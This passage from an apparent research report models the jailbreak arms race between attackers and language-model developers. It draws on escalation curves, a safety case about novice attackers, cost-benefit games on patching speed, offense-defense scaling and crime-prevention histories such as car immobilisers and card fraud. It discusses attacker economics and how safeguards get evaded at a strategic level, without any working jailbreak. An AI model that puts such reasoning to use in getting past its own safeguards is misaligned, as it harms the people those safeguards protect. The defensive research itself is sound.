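A race has not necessarily settled when b is zero, because the curve describes only losses, not the effort on each side.

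Johnson and colleagues also found that Afghan provinces with a long first interval escalated faster. Their fitted line was b = 0.91 × log₁₀(first interval in days) − 1.25. A province whose first two fatal days were 100 days apart would have a b of 0.57, and its tenth interval would be about 27 days. Forecasts from the first interval alone were off by at most an order of magnitude. But only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve, so the sample leaves out the places where the army was well ahead.

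### Why attacks speed up

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar curve but explained it differently. They studied attacks by 910 organisations between 1968 and 2008 and estimated an exponent of about 1, so a group's tenth interval was typically about a tenth of its first. They argued that attacks become more frequent because each one attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks in parallel, and not because any individual attack takes less time to prepare. Using size estimates for 80 groups, they showed that larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks. They also objected that the lead in Johnson's race was abstract and hard to connect to real events.

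In *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events*, Johnson (2011) had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. He wrote that the lead could grow for any reason, including recruitment, and that nobody had reliable numbers of insurgents for each province. The reply is fair, but it also shows that the theory rules out little. Clauset and Gleditsch's explanation is more testable.

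The disagreement matters for jailbreaks because the number of people trying them can change quickly. If the time between jailbreaks shrinks while the number of users doubles, attackers may have made no progress against the safeguards.

b can also change over time. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* found that the intervals between attacks shortened over the first half of the run-up to an especially deadly attack and lengthened over the second. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) estimated b repeatedly, from 50 attacks at a time, to catch such changes. Clauset and Gleditsch found that none of the organisations they studied slowed down progressively, even those that stopped attacking.

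### What a jailbreak series would need

To fit the curve to jailbreaks, researchers would need the discovery dates of successive jailbreaks of the same kind, such as universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, against one developer's safeguards. Publication dates would also depend on how willing attackers were to disclose what they found. The institute's figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours can't be used because they are search times on two different systems, not intervals between discoveries.

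A useful series would also need to be long. Kandahar alone supplied 132 intervals, and detecting a change in b with the drone study's method would require well over 50 jailbreaks. Researchers would have to count near-duplicates as one jailbreak. They would also need to know how many people were searching and when the developer released new models or safeguards, since each release might restart the count. Developers probably hold much of this information, but their published reports contain far less.

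In *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, Johnson's group used the Red Queen analysis from earlier studies of cyberattacks and automated trading to forecast that people would be misusing AI on social media every day by mid-2024. The forecast does not cover how often safeguards would fail.

### When attackers give up

Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on the idea that attackers stop when a jailbreak takes more effort than it is worth to them. They focus on novices who attempt to cause large-scale harm, and define a novice as someone with little experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. The developer pays testers to get the model to fulfil a set of harmful requests and records how long they spend getting round the safeguards. It then adds that time to the time a novice would need with an unprotected model, and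 compares the total with a "willingness to pay" distribution, an estimate of how long different novices would persist.

Suppose a project needs 30 harmful answers and an unprotected model would provide three useful ones a day. A novice would have all 30 in ten days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, he has them on day 50. A novice willing to persist for 60 days still gets them, but one willing to persist for only 30 gives up first.

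The method assumes, among other things, that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also call the method a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities a developer should try to measure.

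Fast patching also looks more valuable once the attacker's labour is counted. In a 60-day project where each jailbreak takes 7 hours to find, an attacker facing two-week patching needs about four jailbreaks, or 29 hours of searching. With 24-hour patching he needs about 46, or 325 hours. The model is still open 77% of the time, but keeping it open takes eleven times as much work. Someone willing to spend 100 hours would finish the project under two-week patching but abandon it under 24-hour patching.

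### A game of cost and value

The following game, also devised for this report, adds a developer that responds. In a given month, 1,000 people want a jailbreak. Of these, 900 would spend less than 5 hours finding one, 90 would spend less than 50 hours and 10 would spend less than 1,000. Each person who succeeds costs the developer $1,000 in harm. The developer chooses how many hours a jailbreak takes to find, and each of those hours costs it $1,000 a month in staff, computing and annoyed customers. Everyone in the game knows these numbers.

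| Hours needed for a jailbreak | People who succeed | Harm | Cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| 50 | 10 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The developer does best at 50 hours of difficulty. It could stop the last ten people, but that would cost far more than the harm they do. Stopping everyone makes sense only if protection becomes about 95 times cheaper, at roughly $10 per hour of difficulty.

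Whether the race settles at 50 hours depends on the ten people who remain. Suppose one of them needs one jailbreak a month and could spend 100 hours developing a technique that cuts his search time from 50 hours to 25. He would recover the 100 hours after four months. If the model's developer restores the old difficulty within one month, he loses 75 hours overall, so he has no reason to develop the technique. But if all ten share it, they save 250 hours in the first month, well over the 100 it took to develop. Sharing can therefore keep a race going that would settle if attackers worked alone, while fast patching helps to settle it.

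The race settles when the next increase in protection would cost more than the harm it prevents, and the next technique would cost more than its users would together save before the patch. Those costs and values must also stay roughly the same. Neither side then has a reason to try anything new, although ordinary searching and patching continue, as does some misuse.

The race can cycle if the developer reacts only to recent misuse. At a difficulty of 50 hours, it sees $10,000 of harm against $50,000 of protection costs and may conclude that it is overspending. It lowers the difficulty to 5 hours, 90 people come back, harm rises to $100,000, and it raises the difficulty again. Alternating monthly costs an average of $82,500, compared with $60,000 for staying at 50 hours, so a developer that also considered earlier misuse would avoid this cycle.

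Another cycle arises even if both sides plan carefully. Suppose the developer can screen thoroughly for only one of two techniques at a time, and attacks succeed 90% of the time with the unscreened technique and 10% with the screened one. Attackers move to the unscreened technique, the developer follows, and the attackers move back. The best either side can do is choose at random, which gives a success rate of 50%. Game theorists call this a mixed-strategy equilibrium. The race can be settled even while both sides keep switching between known techniques, because the success rate stays steady and neither side gains from a different plan.

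Escalation continues indefinitely only if the stakes keep rising. Suppose each new model doubles both the time people would spend on a jailbreak and the harm they do with it. The developer's best choice is then 100 hours, and its total cost doubles to $120,000, while the number of successful attackers stays at ten. The next model doubles the hours and the cost again. If attackers valued jailbreaks more but did no more harm, the escalation would end once the time they would spend had quadrupled, because the developer would then save money by letting the 90 people back in.

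The game leaves out other developers. If a rival's equally useful model takes only 8 hours to jailbreak, nobody will spend longer than that on the developer's model. The developer can then drive away all 1,000 people by setting the difficulty at 8 hours, for $8,000 a month. It appears to have almost won its own race, but 100 people are now misusing the rival's model instead. A race may therefore settle at one company because misuse has been displaced to another.

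More formal games between attackers and developers have begun to appear. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. In simulated contests of 100 rounds against four language models, successful jailbreaks formed clusters of similar prompts without a defence. With an automated defender that also anticipated attacks, only isolated jailbreaks remained, so searching near a known one brought diminishing returns. The paper calls this state a "robust local equilibrium", local because it covers variations on known attacks. An attacker with an entirely new idea could still restart the race.

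### What happens when both sides invest more

Attackers and developers are both getting better tools, which has much the same effect as more investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side benefits when both invest more. One of their models concerns software flaws that an attacker finds and the defender has not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find a of them and the defender's is enough to find d, the expected number left for the attacker to use is

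a × (N − d) / N

where neither a nor d can exceed N. With ten flaws and equal effort, two discoveries each leave the attacker 1.6 usable flaws. Five each leave 2.5, eight each leave 1.6 again, and ten each leave none. More investment helps the attacker at first because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

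They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce it. A fully defended point must be safe, and the defender must be able to defend every point if it spends enough. If it spends less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. Finally, overall success must depend on success at individual points, so that the attacker can do some damage if there is at least one gap and none otherwise.

For jailbreaks, the second condition is the doubtful one. Software has a finite number of flaws, but people can phrase a harmful request in practically unlimited ways. If those phrasings exploit a modest number of underlying weaknesses, a developer could eventually cover them all. If they don't, jailbreaking is more like another of Garfinkel and Dafoe's cases, missile defence, where the defender can't fill the sky with interceptors. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, two missiles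 get through with ten on each side, and twenty get through with a hundred on each side. The attacker keeps gaining however many both sides add. A classifier that misses 1% of attempts has the same problem, since ten times as many attempts mean ten times as many successes unless the developer bans the accounts responsible.

The flaw model also covers a single round in which no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that extra rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not examined this in depth. New flaws are a bigger problem because every new language model may have its own. If each release had ten new flaws and each side found eight, attackers would get an average of 1.6 usable flaws per release while both kept searching. Losses would be steady, but the race would be open-ended because a developer that stopped searching would soon lose ground.

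Better automated tools could still favour developers. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that such tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker. A developer would benefit in this way if it searched for jailbreaks with the same AI systems its attackers use, and searched before they did.

A race that settles can still be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper that Dafoe co-wrote, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes large armies and the wars that break out are big. The cost-and-value game behaves similarly, although jailbreakers are not rival states. The developer spends little when protection is very cheap, heavily when it is expensive but still worth buying, and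 nothing when it is too expensive to justify.

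## Histories of particular crimes

Language models are too new for anyone to know whether the race over jailbreaks will settle, but some races between offenders and manufacturers have run for decades. The races over safes, cars, payment cards and counterfeit coins show how such races end, how long preventive measures last and where offenders go when they are blocked.

### Safes and safe-breakers

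From about 1790, Joseph Bramah's London lock-making firm displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Nobody collected until 1851, when Alfred Hobbs, an American who worked for a rival lock maker, opened it after about 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Bramah's offer was much like a modern jailbreak bounty, and it also produced a figure for how many hours an expert needed to break the defence. The lock's survival for some sixty years is weaker evidence of its security than it seems, because few people with Hobbs's skill had spent as many hours on it as he did.

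Ekblom describes George Bliss, an American bank burglar of the Victorian era, who bought new combination locks as they came on the market to study them. He invented a small device that revealed which numbers a bank's staff had used, so he only had to work out their order. His story doesn't show how many other burglars copied him.

Other burglars forced a bank employee to open the lock. In the 1870s American manufacturers began selling time locks, which nobody can open before a set hour, so threatening the cashier at night became pointless. Burglars also attacked the safe itself, with explosives and later with cutting torches, and manufacturers answered with tougher steel. Each improvement delayed burglars for a while, consistent with the prediction of obsolescence.

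By the 1990s safe-breaking had almost died out, partly because of better technology. Safes also held less money as employers began paying wages into bank accounts and shoppers began paying by card, so a burglar could expect less cash for the same work and risk. Ekblom suggests that specialisation may also have made safe-breakers easier for the police to identify.

Nobody can say how much each cause contributed. Ekblom and Pease (2014), in *Innovation and Crime Prevention*, point out that recorded crime figures keep the same label for a crime even when its methods change. Blowing open a safe and stealing a laptop would both count as burglary, so the figures don't show when safe-breaking declined or what safe-breakers did next.

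Jailbreaking could decline for similar reasons, either because safeguards become too hard to beat or because a free model without safeguards gives equally useful answers. A decline in jailbreaking is therefore good news only if misuse also declines.

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

A steering lock stops a thief from turning the wheel without the key. In the early 1960s West Germany required one on every car, including those already on the road. Car theft fell substantially and stayed lower. Britain introduced steering locks about a decade later, but only on new cars. Thieves took far fewer of the new cars and more of the older ones, so the locks did little to reduce car theft overall in the first years. The criminologist Barry Webb's 1994 evaluation of steering locks covered both countries.

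British thieves could keep stealing older cars for years. In 1997, Ekblom put the half-life of Britain's cars at ten years. At that rate, half of the cars without locks would still be on the road ten years after the change, and a quarter after twenty. West German thieves had no unprotected cars to move to, so they would have had to learn to defeat the lock, choose another crime or give up.

The comparison suggests that the amount of displacement depends on the preventive measure as well as the offenders' determination. It isn't a controlled experiment, because the two countries had different police, cars and thieves, and acted at different times. But a later and much better study also found displacement to older cars.

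### The engine immobiliser

An electronic immobiliser prevents a car from starting unless it detects the right key. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that made the device compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Many manufacturers installed it before the deadline. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

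This sudden change gave economists something close to an experiment. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used records of all cars stolen in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008 to study 24 common models. They compared cars of the same model made before and after the immobiliser became standard. Because manufacturers made the change in different years, the comparison could allow for a car's age, its year of manufacture and the general trend in theft.

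| Effect on the theft rate | As reported | Exact conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with a standard immobiliser | −72% | −51% |
| Cars without one, after the change | +26% | +30% |
| Net effect | −46% | −37% |

The two columns differ because the study reported changes in the logarithm of the theft rate as percentages. This approximation is good for small changes but overstates large falls. The simple averages are close to the exact conversion. Each year, thieves took about 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without a standard immobiliser and 1.9 of every 1,000 with one, a difference of 52%.

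On either reading, the rise in thefts of older cars offset only part of the gain. That rise could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Van Ours and Vollaard also checked motorcycle theft and found that it had been falling since at least 1995. Car thieves may have moved to crimes the study did not examine, but the evidence fits the prediction of partial displacement fairly well.

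The immobiliser mainly stopped the less committed thieves. Its effect was about twice as large for the two cheapest classes of car as for the others. For executive cars, which thieves stole at about four times the rate of small city cars, the study found no statistically clear effect. Teenage joyriders probably gave up, while thieves who stole expensive cars for resale could steal the key first or haul the car away on a truck.

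Thieves could not see an immobiliser from the street, but they could guess whether a car had one from its age and shape. Dutch number plates indicate a car's age, and a new body shape often meant that the model had changed. Cars made just before immobilisers became standard had lower theft rates than older unprotected cars, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected ones. If so, this was a small diffusion of benefits, like the one on the buses with cameras. The researchers had too little data on cars from just before the change to be sure.

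Thieves took about ten years to find a reliable way of defeating the immobiliser itself. They reprogrammed the car's electronics, which took preparation and technical knowledge that most occasional thieves lacked. In January 1996, more than two years before the requirement took effect, Down To Earth's *Not so easy* (1996) had reported security experts' fears that skilled thieves might intercept the immobiliser's code. Siemens was already using cryptography to make interception less useful.

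The immobiliser became partly obsolete, as Ekblom's theory predicts, but slowly. Its history is also evidence against a strong version of his warning about uniform targets. Van Ours and Vollaard note that putting the same kind of device in every new car gave thieves a reason to concentrate on defeating it, yet on average it protected cars equally well for up to ten years after it became standard.

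Ten years was long enough to make the measure worthwhile. An immobiliser added at most €50 to the cost of a car, and the study put the cost of each prevented theft at about €1,500. Using the exact net effect raises that to about €1,900, still well below other researchers' estimates of the harm from one theft, which ranged from €5,000 to €12,000. Other countries had good results too. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, gives immobilisers in Australia its top rating, "Effective". In parts of Australia and Canada, the law also covered cars already on the road, as West Germany's steering-lock law had.

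### Keyless cars

Car makers reopened the arms race with thieves by introducing keyless cars, which unlock and start when they detect the key nearby. This saves drivers from taking the key out of a pocket, but it also gives thieves a radio link to attack. With suitable equipment, thieves can drive a car away without touching its key.

In February 2025 the British government estimated that thieves used electronic devices in about 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. It introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess or supply such devices for stealing vehicles, punishable by up to five years in prison. Some of these thieves would presumably have used another method if they hadn't had the devices, so the devices presumably caused fewer extra thefts than the 40% suggests.

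The bill targeted copying more than innovation. Building the equipment takes skill, but a thief who buys it needs very little. The supply of physical equipment is also easier to police than the supply of jailbreaks, which may be only a few paragraphs of text.

Keyless theft differs from ordinary obsolescence because carmakers changed the design for customers' convenience and made a working protection easier to get round. In Killias's terms, the new technology opened a breach. Ekblom and Pease had already described vehicle security as a temporary advantage for the preventers, and credited it with much of the fall in crime across the Western world in the 1990s. A developer that gives its language model a new ability, such as reading web pages, may likewise weaken safeguards that had been working.

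### Payment cards

Chip and PIN replaced the magnetic stripe and the signature with a chip that is hard to copy and a number the customer types in. British banks and shops had largely adopted it by 2006. The change made counterfeit cards much less useful in British shops, but it did not protect purchases where the shop never sees the card. Fraud on those purchases grew strongly over the next few years.

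UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers the later part of the arms race in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. It calls these purchases "remote", meaning online, by phone or by post.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £16.3m | £4.7m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £506.4m | £412.5m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
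| Remote purchase cases | 1.44m | 2.05m | 2.43m | 2.13m | 3.20m |

The arms race over counterfeit cards is almost settled. UK Finance attributes the long decline in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chips in Britain and their gradual adoption elsewhere. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeits in countries that have not yet adopted chips, which are now vulnerable in the same way as Britain's older cars.

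Remote purchases account for 71% of losses on British cards. Some of that fraud was probably displaced from counterfeiting, but the figures can't show how much because they cover defrauded cards rather than individual offenders. Online shopping also grew enormously over the same period and would have attracted fraud even without chip and PIN.

Banks responded mainly by checking that the real customer was making the purchase, for example by sending a one-time passcode to the customer's phone. Britain began enforcing rules on such checks for online purchases in March 2022. Which?, a British consumer organisation, writes that the checks "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. UK Finance's figures show that remote purchase cases fell by 12% between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 50% in the next two years to a record 3.2 million. Criminals had learned to trick customers into revealing their passcodes.

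The passcodes still made fraud less profitable. The average loss per remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so criminals needed more than twice as many cases to steal slightly less in total. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* notes that they have to target more and more people. Fast patching similarly makes extra work for jailbreakers. Counting only successful attacks would make both defences look worse than they are.

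Card fraud remained an open-ended race between banks and criminals from 2016 to 2025, even though total losses stayed between £525 million and £671 million every year and fell by about a third relative to card spending. Losses held steady because banks blocked more attempted fraud (£1.33 billion in 2025, compared with £986 million in 2016) while criminals kept changing their methods.

The newest figures cover the first half of 2026. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses to unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, fell by 2% from a year earlier to £343.5 million. Cases fell by 17% to 1.64 million. Card fraud makes up nearly all such cases, though these figures don't separate remote purchases from other card fraud. Losses to authorised fraud, in which criminals persuade account holders to send the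 money themselves, rose by 22% to £316 million.

This looks like displacement from attacking the payment system to deceiving its users, although different criminals may be responsible for the two kinds of fraud. The 2025 figures strengthen the case. Banks can show customers whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which helps when a criminal has diverted a payment meant for a solicitor or a builder. Losses to most scams of that kind fell to their lowest since at least 2020. The check is little help when the customer wants to pay a dishonest seller or a fake investment firm, and losses to scams of this kind rose by 35% to a record £437 million. Part of the increase may come from older crimes, since victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded.

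UK Finance wants technology and telephone companies to help pay for fraud prevention, so it has reason to emphasise scams that begin on their services. The loss totals themselves come from its members' records.

Language model developers may face a similar change as their classifiers improve. An attacker who can't find a jailbreak could take over a trusted customer's account or lie to get vetted access. Neither would count as a jailbreak, so a developer that measured only jailbreaks would miss this displacement.

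### False coins on the London Underground

At the end of the 1980s, London Underground installed ticket machines throughout its network. The machines accepted slugs, or false coins, in place of 50p coins. These slugs were easy to make, and the Underground had to modify the machines. Soon after the modifications stopped the 50p slugs, false £1 coins began to appear, although they were much harder to make.

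Clarke, Cody and Natarajan (1994), in *Subway Slugs*, concluded that the £1 slugs were not a case of displacement, although they looked like one. They studied where people had used the slugs. Ordinary passengers and delinquents may have been responsible for most of the earlier slugs, but several organised groups seemed to have been taking large sums from machines at particular clusters of stations. These groups had the most to lose from the modifications and were the most likely to have the skill to make £1 slugs, yet the £1 slugs did not appear at the same clusters of stations. The researchers inferred that someone would have made £1 slugs even if the machines had not been modified.

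The study's argument assumes that the organised groups would have kept to their old stations. A group that changed coins and stations at once would have looked like newcomers. Even so, the study is a useful warning against inferring cause from timing. When a new jailbreak appears a week after a patch, the patch may have prompted it, or someone may already have been working on it for months.

Clarke and colleagues judged the Underground's measures highly effective. They also thought the Underground could have anticipated the problem when designing the machines, and might have prevented it by spending more on them at the start. In Ekblom's terms this was a design failure, since the machines were vulnerable from the day they were installed. Passengers have since largely stopped paying with coins, so there is little reason for this arms race to resume.

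### Why some races settled and others reopened

These four races are not a random sample, because criminologists tend to write about a measure when it had a striking effect or when offenders found a clever way round it. A lock that worked for forty years or a device that failed in its first week may never get an article. The histories therefore can't show how long a typical measure lasts or what proportion of races settle. Evaluations of many schemes are a better guide to the average amount of displacement, but individual histories are more useful for seeing how a race came to settle or reopen.

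The redesigns differed in whether they removed the opportunity or left a person guarding it. A time lock meant that the cashier could not open the safe for a burglar at night, and a chip made copied card details useless at a modern shop till. With a one-time passcode, the customer can still give a criminal access, and criminals took about two years to exploit this on a large scale. The immobiliser had a similar weakness from the start, because a thief could steal the key.

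This difference complicates the prediction that broad measures outlast narrow ones. Chips and passcodes both protect a huge range of transactions, but chips have restrained counterfeiting for far longer. A measure's breadth seems to have mattered less than what it depended on. Leaving a dangerous ability out of a language model would be the equivalent of removing the opportunity for a crime. Refusal training leaves the ability in place and relies on the model to recognise every harmful request for it.

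New technology disrupted several of these races, and the thieves usually didn't invent it. Car makers introduced keyless entry and shops began selling online because customers liked the convenience. Innovation can also end a race by removing the reward, as happened when safe-breaking and coin fraud faded as people used less cash. These cases fit the prediction that a race settles only while conditions are stable or the target is losing value.

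The share of targets protected made the clearest difference. Partial coverage can become nearly complete if unprotected targets wear out. By 2010, almost 90% of cars in the Netherlands had immobilisers, compared with about a third in the United States, which had not required them. Thieves who wanted recent cars to sell ran out of easy ones within a few years, while joyriders, who would take almost anything, could keep stealing old cars for longer.

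A developer that patches its own hosted model protects every user of that model at once, as West Germany did with its cars. Across the whole market, coverage is closer to Britain's, because the patch doesn't change rivals' models or open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Downloaded models don't wear out as cars do, but they do fall behind newer ones. Someone who needs the most capable model available may soon have no alternative, like the thief who wanted a recent car, but someone who only wants help writing scam emails can keep using an old model for years.

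## Statistical evaluations and interviews with offenders

Criminologists have evaluated hundreds of preventive measures by comparing the amount of crime before and after each one. Together, these evaluations are a better guide than the histories of a few well-known crimes to what usually happens when a crime becomes harder to commit. Interviews with shoplifters help explain how offenders learn about a measure. The evidence closest to the misuse of language models comes from police action against websites that sell cyberattacks.

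### How often blocked crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention and found 102 that checked for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many checked more than once, for example in several neighbouring areas, which gave 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

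Two reviewers independently coded each observation. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, they recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a rise in burglary in the next street could count as displacement even if it had another cause. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the crimes that moved elsewhere with the crimes prevented. When displacement occurred in those studies, it tended to be smaller than the gain.

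CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has published a newer systematic review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers studies up to March 2021. It reports some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it (55%), and diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). Both figures are much higher than those from 2009, partly because CREST counted studies rather than observations. If a study checked ten neighbouring areas and found displacement in one, CREST would count the whole study as showing displacement, while Guerette and Bowers would count only one observation in ten. Researchers may also be more likely to look for diffusion when they already suspect it, which would inflate the 91%.

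In 28 of the 38 studies with displacement, crime moved to another place. Researchers know far less about other kinds of displacement, which matter more for jailbreaks. Only one study found that offenders had changed targets, with burglaries of shops and offices rising after a scheme to mark property in homes. Another found that different people had become involved. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, cocaine traffickers recruited port employees to get round the checks. If a developer restricts its most capable model to vetted users, attackers may likewise start recruiting those users.

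*Crime place policy and politics*, a 2024 examination of 17 systematic reviews, also concludes that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. These studies could have missed offenders who moved further away, but Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

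*Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from the European Union's crime prevention network (EUCPN), offers a reason why preventing crime in one place may not move it to another. Much crime depends on an unusually convenient place, such as an industrial estate that empties after working hours. If the owners put up a fence, many thieves are likely to give up because they don't have another place like it. This explanation applies less well to people who misuse language models, because they have many alternatives within a few clicks.

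### Measuring displacement against a control area

To measure displacement, researchers need crime counts from the area with the new measure, the surrounding area to which offenders might move, and a similar control area elsewhere. The following example uses made-up numbers for burglaries on a housing estate that installs better locks.

| Area | Year before | Year after | Expected without the locks | Difference |
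|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate with new locks | 100 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Surrounding streets | 100 | 96 | 90 | +6 |
| Control area | 200 | 180 | – | – |

Burglary fell by 10% in the control area, so without the locks the estate and the surrounding streets should each have had about 90 burglaries. The locks prevented 30 burglaries on the estate, while the surrounding streets had six more than expected. Displacement therefore cancelled 20% of the gain. Without a control area, the fall from 100 to 96 in the surrounding streets would have looked like diffusion.

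Criminologists often express the result as a weighted displacement quotient, which divides the change in the surrounding area by the change in the target area, each relative to the control:

(96/180 − 100/200) / (60/180 − 100/200) = −0.2

A negative result means displacement, and a positive one means diffusion. If the result is below −1, displacement outweighs the gain. Many evaluations don't report the counts needed for such calculations. *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, a review of police projects that each tackled a specific problem, could make a similar comparison for only eight of its studies.

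The estimate of displacement depends heavily on the choice of control area. Suppose burglars displaced from the estate committed ten of the 180 burglaries in the control area. Without them, burglary there would have fallen by 15%, so the estate and the surrounding streets should each have had 85. The locks would then have prevented only 25 burglaries on the estate, and 21 of those would have moved elsewhere (11 to the surrounding streets and ten to the control area). Displacement would be 84%, not 20%. Researchers want a control area close enough to resemble the target, but displaced offenders can reach a nearby area more easily.

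This problem is worse for language models because every public model is about equally easy to reach. If a developer patched one model's biology safeguards, a rival model would be a poor control because blocked users could move to it. Misuse of the patched model for fraud might be a better control, provided that the fraudsters and the people seeking biological help were mostly different people.

### Why these studies say little about adaptation

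A typical evaluation follows a measure for a year or two, which is usually long enough to detect blocked offenders moving to the next street. Adaptation can take much longer. An evaluation of car immobilisers that stopped after two years would have missed the method that thieves developed about a decade later.

Nearby control areas can also hide adaptation. If burglars learn to defeat the estate's new locks and use the same skill in the control area, burglary will rise in both places. Evaluators comparing the two areas will then mistake part of that rise for a general trend. The finding that displacement is usually partial is therefore no evidence that the measures kept working.

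### Whether better security caused the fall in crime

Since the early 1990s, the rates of many common crimes have at least halved in Europe, North America and Australasia. Farrell, Tseloni and colleagues (2011), in *The crime drop and the security hypothesis*, argued that more and better security was a key cause of the decline. Their evidence came from vehicle theft in two countries, where immobilisers and central locking appeared particularly effective.

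Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues (2017), in *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis*, extended the argument to homes in England and Wales. In national crime survey data from 1992 to 2011–12, they looked for "data signatures", or patterns that should appear if security devices had reduced burglary. For example, homes with good security should have become safer relative to homes without it. They concluded that, together, the patterns were strong evidence that better security had helped cause the fall in burglary.

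Many other things changed over the same decades, including policing, imprisonment, drug markets, exposure to lead and the age of the population. Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni (2014), in *Why the Crime Drop?*, put 17 explanations through four tests. An explanation had to work in different countries and fit the earlier decades when crime was rising. It also had to allow for crimes that rose while most were falling, and for differences in when each fall began. Only the security hypothesis passed all four. But Farrell and colleagues chose the tests and already favoured the explanation that passed. A cause that was important in only one country would also fail.

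Critics can also object that better car locks don't directly explain why violence fell. Farrell and colleagues reply with two hypotheses. The keystone crime hypothesis is that some crimes make others possible, as when robbers use a stolen car. The debut crime hypothesis is that many offenders start with an easy theft, so fewer teenagers begin a criminal career once easy thefts disappear. *Did violence fall after property crime?* (Farrell, Tseloni and Chenevoy, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that some kinds of violence fell about three years after property crime. This order fits both hypotheses but doesn't prove that the fall in property crime caused the fall in violence.

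Another possibility is that criminals moved online, where traditional crime figures often missed their crimes. This could explain part of the later decline but not its beginning, because few people were online in the early 1990s.

If the security hypothesis is right, prevention can stay ahead of offenders for two decades across whole countries. This is consistent with Ekblom's view that individual measures become obsolete, because manufacturers and householders kept improving their security throughout. The debut hypothesis is also relevant to language models. If people usually start with casual jailbreaks, blocking those might reduce serious misuse later, even if the safeguards could not stop experts.

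### What shoplifters know and how they learn it

Crime figures show that offenders respond to a measure, but not how they learned about it. Lasky, Fisher and Jacques investigated this with active shoplifters in *‘Thinking thief’ in the crime prevention arms race* (2015). According to Inside Retail's *Retail crime why foiling shoplifters takes a team effort*, the shoplifters wore eye-tracking glasses while pretending to steal from shops in two national chains. Shop staff did not detect any of them. The researchers then interviewed the shoplifters about the security measures and how they dealt with them.

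The shoplifters usually ignored mirrors and public viewing screens, though a few used them to watch the staff. They did not consider cameras an effective deterrent, because they assumed the cameras were dummies or nobody was watching. Uncertainty about which cameras were real had deterred the schoolchildren on the English buses, but these shoplifters took it as a reason to carry on. Many still took precautions against the cameras, so the cameras did make stealing take some extra effort.

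Security tags that set off an alarm at the exit deterred many of the shoplifters. They also tended to avoid goods that staff kept locked up or near the till. But many knew from experience that frequent false alarms made employees complacent about the tags, so there was no need to defeat the technology itself. A classifier that flags too many harmless conversations could make the staff who review them complacent too.

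Offenders also learn from each other. Hayes (2018), a specialist in retail crime, writes that they adapt mostly because of what they have heard, for example that staff at a certain shop never stop anyone. A researcher at Texas State University told Loss Prevention Media that offenders share ways of disabling tags online, which helps amateurs improve. The same researcher, who had just finished interviewing many offenders, found that experienced shoplifters often responded to preventive measures by displacement.

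In a later British study, Armitage and colleagues had former offenders walk through stores of two supermarket chains as if they were stealing and explain their decisions aloud, according to The Grocer, a trade magazine. The career shoplifters among them considered tags ineffective because they were easy to remove and shops used them inconsistently. This less favourable view doesn't necessarily mean that tags had become obsolete since the earlier study, because the two groups differed in experience and probably in skill. Pretending to steal also removes the risk of arrest, so both studies may make shoplifters look bolder than they are.

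### Closing the sellers of online attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month to people without technical skill. Customers have included teenagers disrupting online school exams and gamers knocking their opponents offline. Like people who use a public jailbreak, these customers benefit from someone else's expertise.

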